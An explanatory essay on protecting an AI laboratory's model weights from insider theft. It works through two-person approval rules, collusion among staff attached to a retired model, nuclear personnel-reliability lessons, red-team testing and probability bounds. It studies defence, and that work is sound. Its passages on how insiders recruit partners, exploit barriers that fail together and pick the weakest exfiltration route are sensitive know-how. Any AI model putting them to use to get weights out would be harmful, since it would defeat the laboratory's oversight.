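Requiring a second person to agree helps, but the laboratory has to choose that person. Among 200 people who each have a 1% chance of misjudging, there is a 60% chance that at least two do. If employees can pick their own approver, one of those two may choose the other. If the laboratory assigns approvers at random, the chance that at least one mistaken person gets a mistaken approver is only about 2%.

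All these figures assume that people make mistakes independently, but colleagues hear the same arguments. In the extreme case, all 200 always reach the same conclusion. The chance that anyone misjudges is then only 1%, but when one person is wrong everyone is, so a second opinion doesn't help.

### Working out the two-person rule

At the illustrative laboratory, the expected number of people who become willing to steal the weights is 200 × 1/10,000 = 0.02 a year. If theft takes two people, and each becomes willing independently, the calculation has to count pairs. A group of 200 contains 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 pairs, so the expected number of willing pairs is

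19,900 × (1/10,000)² ≈ 0.0002 a year

That is a hundredfold reduction, but it assumes that both people become willing in the same year. If people stay willing, the expected number of willing pairs over five years is about 0.005, compared with 0.001 if willingness lasts only a year.

A willing pair is more likely to form through recruitment than by coincidence. If a willing person can persuade a partner one time in five, the probability of a willing pair is 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.004 a year, 20 times as high as for independent pairs. The rule then cuts the five-year probability of the whole event by a factor of five, from 1.2% to 0.24%.

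A recruiter who is turned down by one colleague may try another, unless the first reports the attempt. Suppose the recruiter keeps asking until someone agrees or reports the attempt. If half of those who refuse report it, the recruiter succeeds about 33% of the time. If only a tenth do, the recruiter succeeds 71% of the time.

| Situation (all rates assumed) | Attempts a year that get past the rule |
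|---|---|
| No rule, one person can act alone | 0.02 |
| Two people become willing independently | 0.0002 |
| A careless approver passes one bad request in 20 | 0.001 |
| One approach, which succeeds one time in five | 0.004 |
| Repeated approaches, half of refusals reported | 0.007 |
| Repeated approaches, a tenth of refusals reported | 0.014 |

Schouten (2019), a psychiatrist who studies insider threats, calls colleagues' unwillingness to report one another a major challenge in *NC3 Insider Threats*. He cites a survey at a large energy organisation in which the main obstacles were that people doubted their reading of what they saw and didn't know how to respond. They were also less likely to act if the other person was senior or if they had doubts about confidentiality. A laboratory can reduce these obstacles with little effort, for example by telling staff that they should report any request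 to bypass an approval, whoever makes it.

An approver may also be careless or deceived. If a busy colleague approves one bad request in 20, that allows 0.001 attempts a year, five times as many as would come from pairs of people who are independently willing. The approver therefore needs enough time and knowledge to understand the request.

The rule must also cover every way of reaching the weights. RAND warns against systems that let someone force a change through or bypass the usual tools and open the files directly. If ten administrators could do this alone, they would add 0.001 expected attempts a year. Thiergart and colleagues suggest enforcing the rule with cryptography, by splitting a secret between two people so that neither can use it alone.

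### Why a shared attachment weakens the rule

Two people who are attached to the same model are not independent risks. The announcement of its retirement may upset both on the same day, and they may already have discussed why they think the decision is wrong. Neither would need a bribe, and either would know to ask the other for help.

Suppose the 20 attached employees are again ten times as likely as the others to become willing, and that an attached person can recruit a partner half the time because they ask each other. The other 180 succeed one time in five. The number of attempts that get past the rule is then

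20 × 0.001 × 0.5 + 180 × 0.0001 × 0.2 = 0.0136 a year

Without the rule it would be 0.038, so the rule reduces attempts by a factor of 2.8 instead of 5. The recruitment rates are assumptions, and there is little direct evidence about such partnerships. Schouten describes a 1990 study of 62 insider crimes in other industries, which found that 92% of insiders who conspired with one another did so for money. Shared devotion may be a rare reason for collusion, or it may be rare only in the banks and warehouses where most such cases occur.

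The usual precaution against collusion is to rotate the people who approve requests, as recommended in the government guidance that the SL5 draft builds on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add mandatory holidays, because irregularities may surface while the usual person is away. Rotating approvers within the team that built the model would not be enough to prevent collusion by people attached to it. One of the two people should come from a department that doesn't work with the model, such as security or finance, and managers should not pair someone with a subordinate who would find it hard to refuse them.

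### What nuclear weapons programmes have learned

The longest-running comparable system is the Personnel Reliability Program, which the US armed forces have used since the Cold War to decide who may handle nuclear weapons. Before certifying someone, officials consider the person's background investigation, medical record, use of drugs and alcohol, and behaviour at work. They can withdraw certification later if any of these raises concern.

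In *Human reliability and safety in the handling of nuclear weapons* (1991), the physician Herbert Abrams estimated that roughly 2.5% to 5% of certified people were removed each year. At the illustrative laboratory, that would be five to ten people a year, compared with 0.02 expected theft attempts. Even if the removals included every future thief, at least 250 people would lose their jobs or duties for each thief removed. That may be acceptable if removal means a transfer without stigma, as many military removals for illness can be, but not if it ends a career.

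The programme has also missed dangerous people. Schouten recounts four cases that Abrams found in a single year at the Bangor submarine base in Washington State, where about 1,000 people were certified. One certified service member died by suicide, one committed a murder-suicide and two committed murder. Abrams chose these cases as examples, so four in 1,000 is not a fair estimate of the general failure rate. The cases also involved violence, which may have different warning signs from theft.

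Like Sagan, Schouten thinks that screening at entry is not enough, because most insiders probably develop their intentions after joining. Colleagues often do notice something. In a study of 49 cases of computer sabotage that he cites, managers or co-workers had seen worrying behaviour in 97%. (As with the red flags for fraud, there is no matching figure for innocent staff.)

An organisation can be slow to act on worries about someone whose expertise it needs. The US Justice Department believes that Bruce Ivins, a leading anthrax researcher at an Army laboratory, carried out the anthrax mailings that killed five people in 2001. He eventually lost his laboratory access over safety violations. An AI company may likewise hesitate to suspend one of the few people who understand its best model.

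We can't tell how much of the nuclear record is due to screening, because guards, locks, two-person rules and the weapons themselves also make theft difficult. Schouten reports that the difficulty of recruiting insiders at nuclear facilities appears to have deterred terrorists, which suggests that the combination helps. Screening alone would probably help an AI laboratory less, particularly since its model weights fit on a memory card.

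### Slower research and fewer critics

Every limit on access slows researchers down. If each of the 200 people needed two approvals a week and each took an approver ten minutes, approvals would take about 67 hours a week, almost the working time of two full-time employees. Researchers could lose much more time waiting for an approver, especially when a training run fails at night. Compartments also make it harder to combine ideas from different projects, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider a particular problem in AI research. Their strictest level also bans remote work, restricts travel and includes living quarters on site.

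The experts consulted mostly agreed that such measures were costly but necessary for strong protection. They disagreed about whether the benefit was worth it for a particular organisation. That depends on what the organisation is protecting, so the answer may differ between a company's newest model and one that open models have already matched.

Narrower access also means that fewer people can find flaws in the model. The arithmetic is the same as for the unilateralist's curse, but here a larger group is better. If each person who studies the weights has an independent 2% chance of noticing a hidden flaw, the chance that at least one person notices it is 98% with 200 people and only 33% with 20. RAND acknowledges that many existing research methods, including popular software for examining a model's internal workings, need full access to the weights and so would not meet its SL3 rules. A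 laboratory that enforced those rules as written might stop its own safety researchers from checking whether the system is safe.

Critics also need to be able to speak. At the fourth of their five levels, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include reviews of what employees publish and rules for social media. Such rules can prevent leaks, but managers could use them to suppress embarrassing findings. Their framework also includes whistleblower protection from the second level up, and a laboratory that tightens access should strengthen that protection at the same time.

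Wider access is useful largely for studying the model, and narrower access is meant to prevent copying, so a laboratory can let many people question the model and run approved experiments on it while letting only a few make or move copies. RAND expects such restricted connections to significantly ease the conflict between security and productivity. Some conflict will remain because some experiments need more freedom than an approved list allows, and the researchers running them would have to work on the isolated network.

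### Power in a few hands

Reducing the number of custodians makes each remaining one a more valuable target. A foreign intelligence service that had 200 possible targets can concentrate on 20. If that made each of them ten times as likely to attempt theft, the smaller group would produce as many attempts as the larger one. RAND's SL5 measures include personal protection for people who handle sensitive material, since someone who refuses a bribe could still give in to a threat.

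A small group can also misuse the model without stealing it. Twenty people chosen by one executive might secretly alter it or use it in ways the rest of the company would oppose, and nobody else could inspect the weights to find out. The two-person rule offers little protection if both people owe their jobs to the person giving the order. Custodians should therefore come from several departments, and someone outside their chain of command, such as a board member or an independent auditor, should be able to inspect what they do.

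### Exclusion by nationality

The government guidance quoted in the SL5 draft lists citizenship and nationality among the criteria for screening outside developers. Applying these criteria to staff would be a blunt way to reduce theft. Suppose 80 of the 200 people who can copy the weights are foreign nationals, and each is twice as likely as a citizen to attempt theft, with the average still at 1 in 10,000 a year. No study has measured either figure for AI staff. Replacing all 80 with citizens would lower expected attempts from 0.02 to about 0.014 a year, a reduction of 29%. Only about one in 1,400 of the people excluded would have attempted a theft in the next five years. Cutting the number of people with this access from 200 to 20, regardless of nationality, would lower expected attempts by people with access by 90%.

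Citizenship is also a poor guarantee of loyalty, since all 209 people in Herbig's espionage database were Americans. Requiring it might even make security worse. Schouten lists the citizenship requirement for handling nuclear materials among the causes of staff shortages in the American weapons programme, and warns that a shrinking talent pool may lead officials to lower their standards for reliability. An AI laboratory that turned away qualified foreign researchers could face the same pressure to give access to citizens it would otherwise reject.

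## How can an overseer set an upper bound on the probability?

The five-year figure of 1.2% for the illustrative laboratory is a best estimate. It uses a value that seems plausible for each factor, so the true probability could be higher or lower. An upper bound is a value that the probability should not exceed, given stated assumptions and a stated confidence. An overseer choosing between two ways to spend a budget mostly needs best estimates, since one option may have the higher bound only because nobody has tested it yet. But when deciding whether to allow access at all, the overseer also needs to know how high the probability could be.

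### Assuming that someone is willing

The laboratory's own record gives a poor upper bound. By the rule of three, five years without a theft are still consistent with a 95% chance of at least one theft in the next five years.

The overseer can instead assume that one insider is determined to steal the weights, and ask only whether the barriers would stop that person. This sets P(attempt), the first factor in the chain, to 1, so the overseer doesn't have to guess how many employees are in debt, angry or attached to the model, or how much more likely such people are to steal. The bound is the same for a spy as for an engineer who wants to rescue a retired model, and it still applies if a loyal employee later becomes disloyal. The laboratory can also test the bound by asking skilled people to try to steal the weights.

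Nuclear security analysts already work this way. In a course on insider protection, Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, teaches them to pick the protection measures that give the adversary the most advantage, then estimate the time and the chance of detection at each step, and build worst-case scenarios from the results (*Developing Vulnerable Paths and Worst-Case Scenarios*, 2007). Durán and Wyss's *Probabilistic Basis and Assessment Methodology For Effectiveness of Protecting Nuclear Materials* extends such calculations to the everyday procedures a site uses to control and count its material.

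An upper bound means little until the overseer describes the insider. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) makes this point about guards, who may be highly effective against three trained attackers but hopeless against ten. For an AI laboratory, the description should cover the insider's access, skills, outside help and time.

The probability of success depends on how long an insider has to try, which is easy to overlook. *Time Dependent Analysis with Dynamic Counter Measure Trees* (2015) breaks an insider attack into steps and countermeasures and calculates the chance of success over ten hours. It concludes that an attacker with ample time is sure to succeed eventually, and that detection and mitigation only slow the attack. Simpler arithmetic shows the same effect. If a barrier fails 10% of the time and an insider can try once a month without consequences, the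 chance of getting through within five years is 1 − 0.9^60, or 99.8%.

A failed try usually has consequences. If half of all failed tries lead to the insider's removal, the chance of ever succeeding drops to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5), or 18%. A bound should therefore cover everything one insider might do over the whole period, including repeated tries.

The bound also covers only one willing insider. At the laboratory's assumed rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of two or more attempts in five years is about 0.5%, so assuming one willing insider is cautious. At ten times that rate, the chance is 26%, and the overseer has to allow for several.

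### What a failed break-in proves

Suppose that testers make 30 realistic attempts to get past a barrier and none succeeds. As with the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the barrier's failure rate q is the solution of (1 − q)^30 = 0.05:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 9.5%

Thirty failures in a row show only that the barrier probably stops at least about nine attempts in ten. One success among the 30 raises the upper bound on an attempt's chance of success to 15%.

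| Attempts | 95% upper bound if none succeeds | If one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 15% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

The attempts have to differ from one another. Repeating one trick thirty times adds little, because the first few tries probably already showed that it doesn't work. If a tester succeeds and the laboratory repairs the gap, the cautious course is to restart the count, because the repaired system has no test record yet.

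The larger limitation is that the bound applies only to attackers like the testers, who can't threaten a colleague's family or spend three years befriending an administrator. Bunn writes that mock attacks on American nuclear facilities have been enormously valuable for finding weaknesses, but always lack some realism because the guards know when the test is taking place. An AI laboratory's security team may also be more alert during an exercise.

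A better test would give the testers the same access and inside knowledge as real employees, without warning the people who approve requests. Delaney and colleagues recommend including scenarios in which the insider works with a powerful outsider, such as a foreign intelligence service.

Some insiders may still be better than any tester at getting past the barrier. If a fifth of willing insiders are, and the barrier never stops them, the bound rises from 9.5% to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.095, or about 28%. More tests by the same people could not bring the bound below 20%.

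### Barriers that fail together

Most laboratories rely on several barriers. A thief might have to get past an approval system, protected storage and an alarm on outgoing data, each of which fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, the probability that all three fail is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. But if they always fail on the same occasions, the probability is 10%. An overseer with no evidence about whether the failures are related can't claim a bound below 10%.

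Insiders are particularly likely to make barriers fail together. An administrator who can approve requests may also be able to change the storage settings and silence the alarm. In Bunn's example, five guards face three attackers. If one guard is secretly on the attackers' side, the other four are in serious trouble. If there were twenty guards, one such insider would make little difference.

Barriers that look unrelated can also share a weakness. Sandia (2005) warned that analysts had been assessing physical and computer security separately, and so missing attacks where hackers disable a sensor before someone walks in.

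Partial dependence is already enough to spoil the multiplication. Suppose that a tenth of each barrier's failures have a cause that disables all three, such as a stolen administrator account. The chance that all three fail is then

0.1 × 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.1)³ = 0.0107

or about 1.1%, eleven times the figure for independent barriers. Nearly all of it comes from the shared cause, so a fourth barrier with the same weakness would lower it only to 1.0%. In reactor safety, the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, reports that the potential for such common-cause failures is often a substantial part of what makes a deficiency risky.

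Adding people can even weaken existing barriers. In *Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Scott Sagan argued that extra security forces may make nuclear sites less secure. In one of his illustrations, as Bunn describes it, a single guard is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points because people relax when others are watching too. The force is then most effective with two guards, at 84%, and useless with six.

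Bunn replied that the result depends on the formula. If each new guard instead lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15% of its current value, the force reaches about 92% and never collapses. No public data showed which formula was more accurate. A laboratory that adds a third signature to its approval forms faces the same uncertainty, but could settle it by sending bad requests through both the two-signature and three-signature versions.

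Combining bounds also lowers the overseer's confidence. If an overseer has a separate 95% bound for each of three barriers, each bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low. The chance that at least one is too low could be as high as 15%, so the guaranteed confidence in all three is 85%. To be 95% confident in all three, the overseer must be 98.3% confident in each. For a barrier with 30 failed attempts, this raises the bound from 9.5% to 12.8%.

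The overseer can avoid both problems by testing the barriers together. If testers make 30 attempts to get the file all the way out of the building and none succeeds, the 9.5% bound applies to the complete system. This bound is much weaker than the 0.1% from multiplication, but it holds even if the barriers are not independent.

### The insider chooses the route

Unlike an earthquake, an insider can look for the weakest point in the defences. Adversarial risk analysis is a method for including this in a risk calculation. The defender models what the attacker wants and believes, works out which attack would seem best to the attacker, and chooses a defence with that reaction in mind.

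*Insider threat modeling* (Joshi, Rios and Rios, 2019) applies the method to a company that must choose between monitoring software, staff training and random audits. The insider sees the company's choice and then picks a small, medium or large attack. Since the company can't know the insider's preferences, it describes them with probability distributions and draws from these 1,000 times. It finds the insider's best attack in each draw and counts how often each size is best.

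The inputs are invented, but the example shows how misjudging an insider's response can change which defence looks best. The company first guessed that an insider who faced monitoring software would choose a large attack only 5% of the time. The model's estimate was 84%. Large attacks in the example are easier to detect and less likely to succeed, so monitoring was more useful than the company had thought. Its score rose from −9.9 to 8.8, while the score for training fell from −7.6 to −10.7.

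A simpler version is enough for an upper bound. Suppose a thief can try to take the weights over the network, with a 20% chance of success, or on a removable drive, with a 10% chance. The laboratory improves its network controls until theft over the network would succeed only 2% of the time.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Network route | 20% | 2% |
| Drive route | 10% | 10% |
| Average, if 80% of thieves always choose the network | 18% | 3.6% |
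| Insider who takes the easier route | 20% | 10% |
| Insider who can try both | up to 30% | up to 12% |

The risk from an insider who takes the easier route has only halved, and spending more on the network would not reduce it further until the laboratory deals with drives. An analyst who assumed that thieves would keep choosing routes as before would instead report a fivefold reduction.

An insider who doesn't know which route is easier might choose at random, and would then have a 6% chance of success after the improvement. Keeping the details of the controls secret therefore has some value, but an upper bound should not rely on secrecy, because the insider may have installed the controls.

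The insider may also choose not to attack. *A Bayesian Correlated Equilibrium for Early Insider-Threat Detection* derives a condition under which the penalty tied to each employee's running risk score is enough to deter misconduct:

penalty × smallest rise in the score ≥ largest immediate gain + largest change in future rewards

If the right-hand side is worth 10 units to the insider and misconduct raises the score by at least 0.25, the penalty must be at least 40. The proof also sets a maximum penalty, above which employees would keep their scores down by doing less than the system recommends.

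To use this condition, an overseer would have to know what a theft is worth to the thief. An employee who believes they are saving a friend may accept almost any penalty. Deterrence can therefore lower an overseer's best estimate, but it should not lower an upper bound the overseer sets by assuming a willing insider.

### The chance that the analysis is wrong

Every bound so far depends on an argument, and the argument may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is really the probability of the event given that the argument is sound. The full probability is

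P(event) = P(event | sound) × P(sound) + P(event | flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose an overseer calculates a risk of 0.01%, but there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk would be 5% if it is. Then

0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0006

The result is 0.06%, six times the calculated figure, and more than four fifths of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Allowing for a mistake matters most when the calculated risk is very small. If the calculated risk had been 10%, the same allowance would have changed it by only 0.05 percentage points.

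Mistakes are common enough to justify an allowance of this size. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1–2% of the time, even though lives depend on them. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors.

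Insider-risk models can also contain errors that change their recommendations. Joshi and colleagues built a second version of their model, in which a good workplace culture can block an attack, and averaged the two versions with weights of 30% and 70%. By their figures, training scored 6.9 and monitoring scored −2.4, so they recommended training. But some intermediate values for the second version don't follow from the paper's own inputs. Recalculating from those inputs gives −4.1 for training and −3.1 for monitoring, which makes monitoring the better choice.

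To judge how likely an argument is to be flawed, Ord and colleagues divide it into its background theory, the model built on that theory and the calculations. At an AI laboratory, the theory might be that nobody can recover the weights from a locked accelerator, and the model might list four ways out of the building. Suppose there is a 98% chance that the theory is adequate, a 93% chance that the model is adequate given the theory, and a 99% chance that the calculations are right. The whole argument then has about a 90% chance of being sound. The model is the most doubtful part here because it is easy to overlook a fifth way out.

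Ord and colleagues acknowledge that extra uncertainty can, in general, just as well mean that the risk is lower than calculated. But when the calculated risk is already close to zero, the true risk can't be much lower, so nearly any error would mean that it is higher.

A second argument that reaches the same conclusion by independent means helps a great deal, even though it could also be flawed. If each argument has a 1% chance of being flawed and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is 0.01%. In the example, this lowers the allowance from 0.05% to 0.0005%.

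Outside criticism can change a bound considerably. Before Brookhaven National Laboratory switched on a new particle collider, some people worried that it might create a form of matter that would destroy the Earth. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts that a team of physicists calculated that, under one set of assumptions, the probability of this was below 1 in 5,000, and called this "a comfortable margin of error". After another physicist, Kent, pointed out problems with the analysis, the team lowered the bound by a factor of ten, to 1 in 50,000, and withdrew its judgement about what risk was acceptable.

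*Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, which examines the same collider, recommends having one team make the case for safety and others look for flaws in it. A laboratory could do this cheaply by paying a group outside its security department to find a route that the analysis missed.

### A full bound for the illustrative laboratory

At first, the laboratory has no tested safeguards. All 200 people can read the file, and nothing shows that a willing insider would fail, so the chance of obtaining the weights has to be set at 1. The later factors also have to be set at 1, because the laboratory's newest model may well be capable of serious harm and a thief who needs only a week would probably finish before anyone outside noticed. Given a willing insider, the bound is therefore 100%.

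Now suppose the laboratory installs sealed storage, a limit on outgoing data and two-person approval. Testers make 30 attempts with a custodian's access and 30 with an ordinary researcher's. They may use any route and retry after failures within each attempt, but none gets a usable copy out. To be 95% confident in both bounds together, the overseer needs 97.5% confidence in each, which gives an upper bound of 11.6% on the chance of success for each kind of insider. The bounds don't require assuming that the barriers are independent, because the testers faced all of them at once.

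The last step is the allowance for a flawed argument. Assume a 10% chance that the tests missed a route or a type of attacker, and that every attempt would succeed if they did. The bound for one willing insider is then

0.9 × 0.116 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.204

or about 20%. Its two parts are nearly equal, with just over 10 percentage points from the limited number of tests and 10 from the possibility of a flaw.

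The overseer again needs an attempt rate to turn this into a five-year probability, and the table gives several. A flaw would help every insider who tried, so the five-year probability is calculated separately for the sound and flawed cases and then averaged.

| Assumption about attempts | Without safeguards | With tested safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| One willing insider, certain to try | 100% | 20% |
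| 3 in 1,000 per person per year, the most that five clean years allow | 95% | 36% |
| 1 in 1,000, ten times the assumed rate | 63% | 16% |
| 1 in 10,000, the assumed rate | 9.5% | 2.0% |

The second row exceeds 20% because it allows for three expected attempts instead of one. It also combines two 95% bounds, so its guaranteed confidence is only 90%.

In the last row, the bound with safeguards is 2.0%, which is higher than the best estimate of 1.2% without them. The bound is higher because it is calculated differently, not because the safeguards increased the risk. The best estimate used assumed values for all three later factors, while the bound sets the last two to 1 and uses only what the tests can support for the chance of obtaining the weights. The two columns can be compared with each other, but neither should be compared directly with a best estimate.

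The table also helps an overseer decide what to measure next. The attempt rate makes the largest difference, moving the bound with safeguards from 2% to 36%, but it takes the longest to measure. Two other inputs can change within months.

| Next step | Bound for one willing insider |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| 60 attempts from each position instead of 30 | 15% |
| Outside review halves the chance of a flaw to 5% | 16% |
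| 300 attempts from each position | 11% |
| 300 attempts and the outside review | 6% |

Doubling the tests and halving the chance of a flaw are worth about the same at first, so the laboratory can start with the cheaper one. More testing soon brings less. After 300 attempts from each position, 10 of the remaining 11 percentage points come from the possible flaw, and the laboratory should spend its next dollar on finding routes that nobody has thought of. (A new tester with a different background may help with both.)

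### Probabilities or security levels?

Many security specialists would object to the whole exercise. The 10% chance of a flaw and the rate of 1 in 1,000 are both guesses, and multiplying guesses gives figures such as 20.4% that look like measurements. Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)*, part of a critical series on how people argue about extreme risks, criticizes writers who assign a nontrivial probability to an implausible claim without much new evidence, and calls for extensive argument to support such numbers. The criticism applies to the allowance for a flawed argument, because an overseer could make almost any system look unsafe by choosing a large enough chance of a flaw.

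An auditor can check for the protections in RAND's security levels, such as requiring two people to approve each copy of a model, without estimating how often anyone tries to steal one. Nuclear regulators similarly specify a "design basis threat", a number of attackers with certain capabilities, and require each site to have a high chance of defeating it. A weapons facility has to withstand a larger threat than a commercial power station.

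But a level leaves out how many people have access and for how long, which an overseer needs to know. Of two laboratories at the same level, one may have 20 people with access and plan to keep its model for a year, while the other has 200 and plans to keep its model for ten years. The second would have 100 times as many person-years of access.

Levels also contain judgements, which are harder to see. Bunn says that choosing a design basis threat is inevitably political, because it weighs what companies must spend on security against the risk that the public must accept. In 2003 American regulators raised the threat that power stations must withstand. The new threat is classified, but according to Bunn it was reportedly far smaller than the four teams of four or five attackers who struck on 11 September 2001. A power station could therefore meet the standard and still be unable to stop an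 attack as large as one that had already happened.

The objection is right about how to report the numbers. Delaney and colleagues consider false precision worse than openly acknowledged uncertainty, and they ask companies to state the strongest arguments against their own safety conclusions. An overseer should say "about 20%, half of it from a judgement that nobody has tested", and add that the total would be 16% if that judgement were 5%, or 29% if it were 20%. A reader who rejects the judgement can then substitute another.

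A standard that requires a "high" chance of defeating a threat already relies on a probability without giving its value, so the objection doesn't show that an overseer can do without probabilities. Any bound needs a description of the attacker, and a security level is best used to provide one. For example, a laboratory that claims SL3 could have testers play the insiders that this level covers, then publish the number of attempts and successes.

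### From a bound to a decision

An overseer should decide what probability is acceptable before calculating the bound, because afterwards they may be tempted to accept whatever number comes out. The acceptable probability depends on how much harm the AI could do. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* argues that the bounds published for the Brookhaven collider were not small given the scale of the catastrophe. A 2% chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people amounts to 200 expected deaths, which few regulators would accept from a factory.

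Suppose the overseer limits the probability to 5% over five years and cautiously assumes an attempt rate of 1 in 1,000. Without safeguards, the best estimate is 1.2%, but the upper bound is 63%. The laboratory may well be safe enough, but it can't show this, so the overseer should restrict access while the laboratory tests its barriers.

With the tested safeguards, the bound falls to 16%, which is still too high. Cutting the group from 200 people to 20 lowers the expected number of attempts from one to 0.1 and the bound to 2.0%, provided that the other 180 lose every connection through which the weights could leave. The laboratory could instead keep all 200 and try to reduce the chance that an attempt succeeds. But even the 6% chance from 300 attempts and an outside review would bring the five-year bound to about 4%, only just below the limit.

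Monitoring is the natural addition when most of the remaining bound comes from possible flaws. Tests and locks cover the routes the laboratory knows about, but an alarm on the weights file may also catch someone using a route nobody foresaw. Monitoring also matters when an insider can try more than once, because the bound then depends on how often a failed attempt leads to discovery.

If the best estimate itself exceeds the limit, more testing alone does not justify granting access. For a model that could help kill millions of people, the overseer might set the limit at 0.1%. The laboratory's 1.2% is twelve times that, so the overseer should withhold access to the weights until new safeguards lower both figures, even if this stops some research. If a retired model is no more capable than one anyone can download for free, its theft adds little harm, and the same figures might not justify any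 restriction.

None of these decisions singles out an individual, because a bound that assumes a willing insider applies equally to all 200 people. It is a reason to change what any one of them could do alone, but not to exclude those who are attached to the model.

The bound goes out of date when the laboratory trains a more capable model, gives more people access or discovers a new way to get the weights out. Delaney and colleagues propose that a company update its safety argument within 14 days of such a change and review it every three months in any case. They also recommend sending regulators the material on insiders in a separate, confidential annex. A full calculation would help a willing insider, because it shows the easiest route to the weights and the chance of success.
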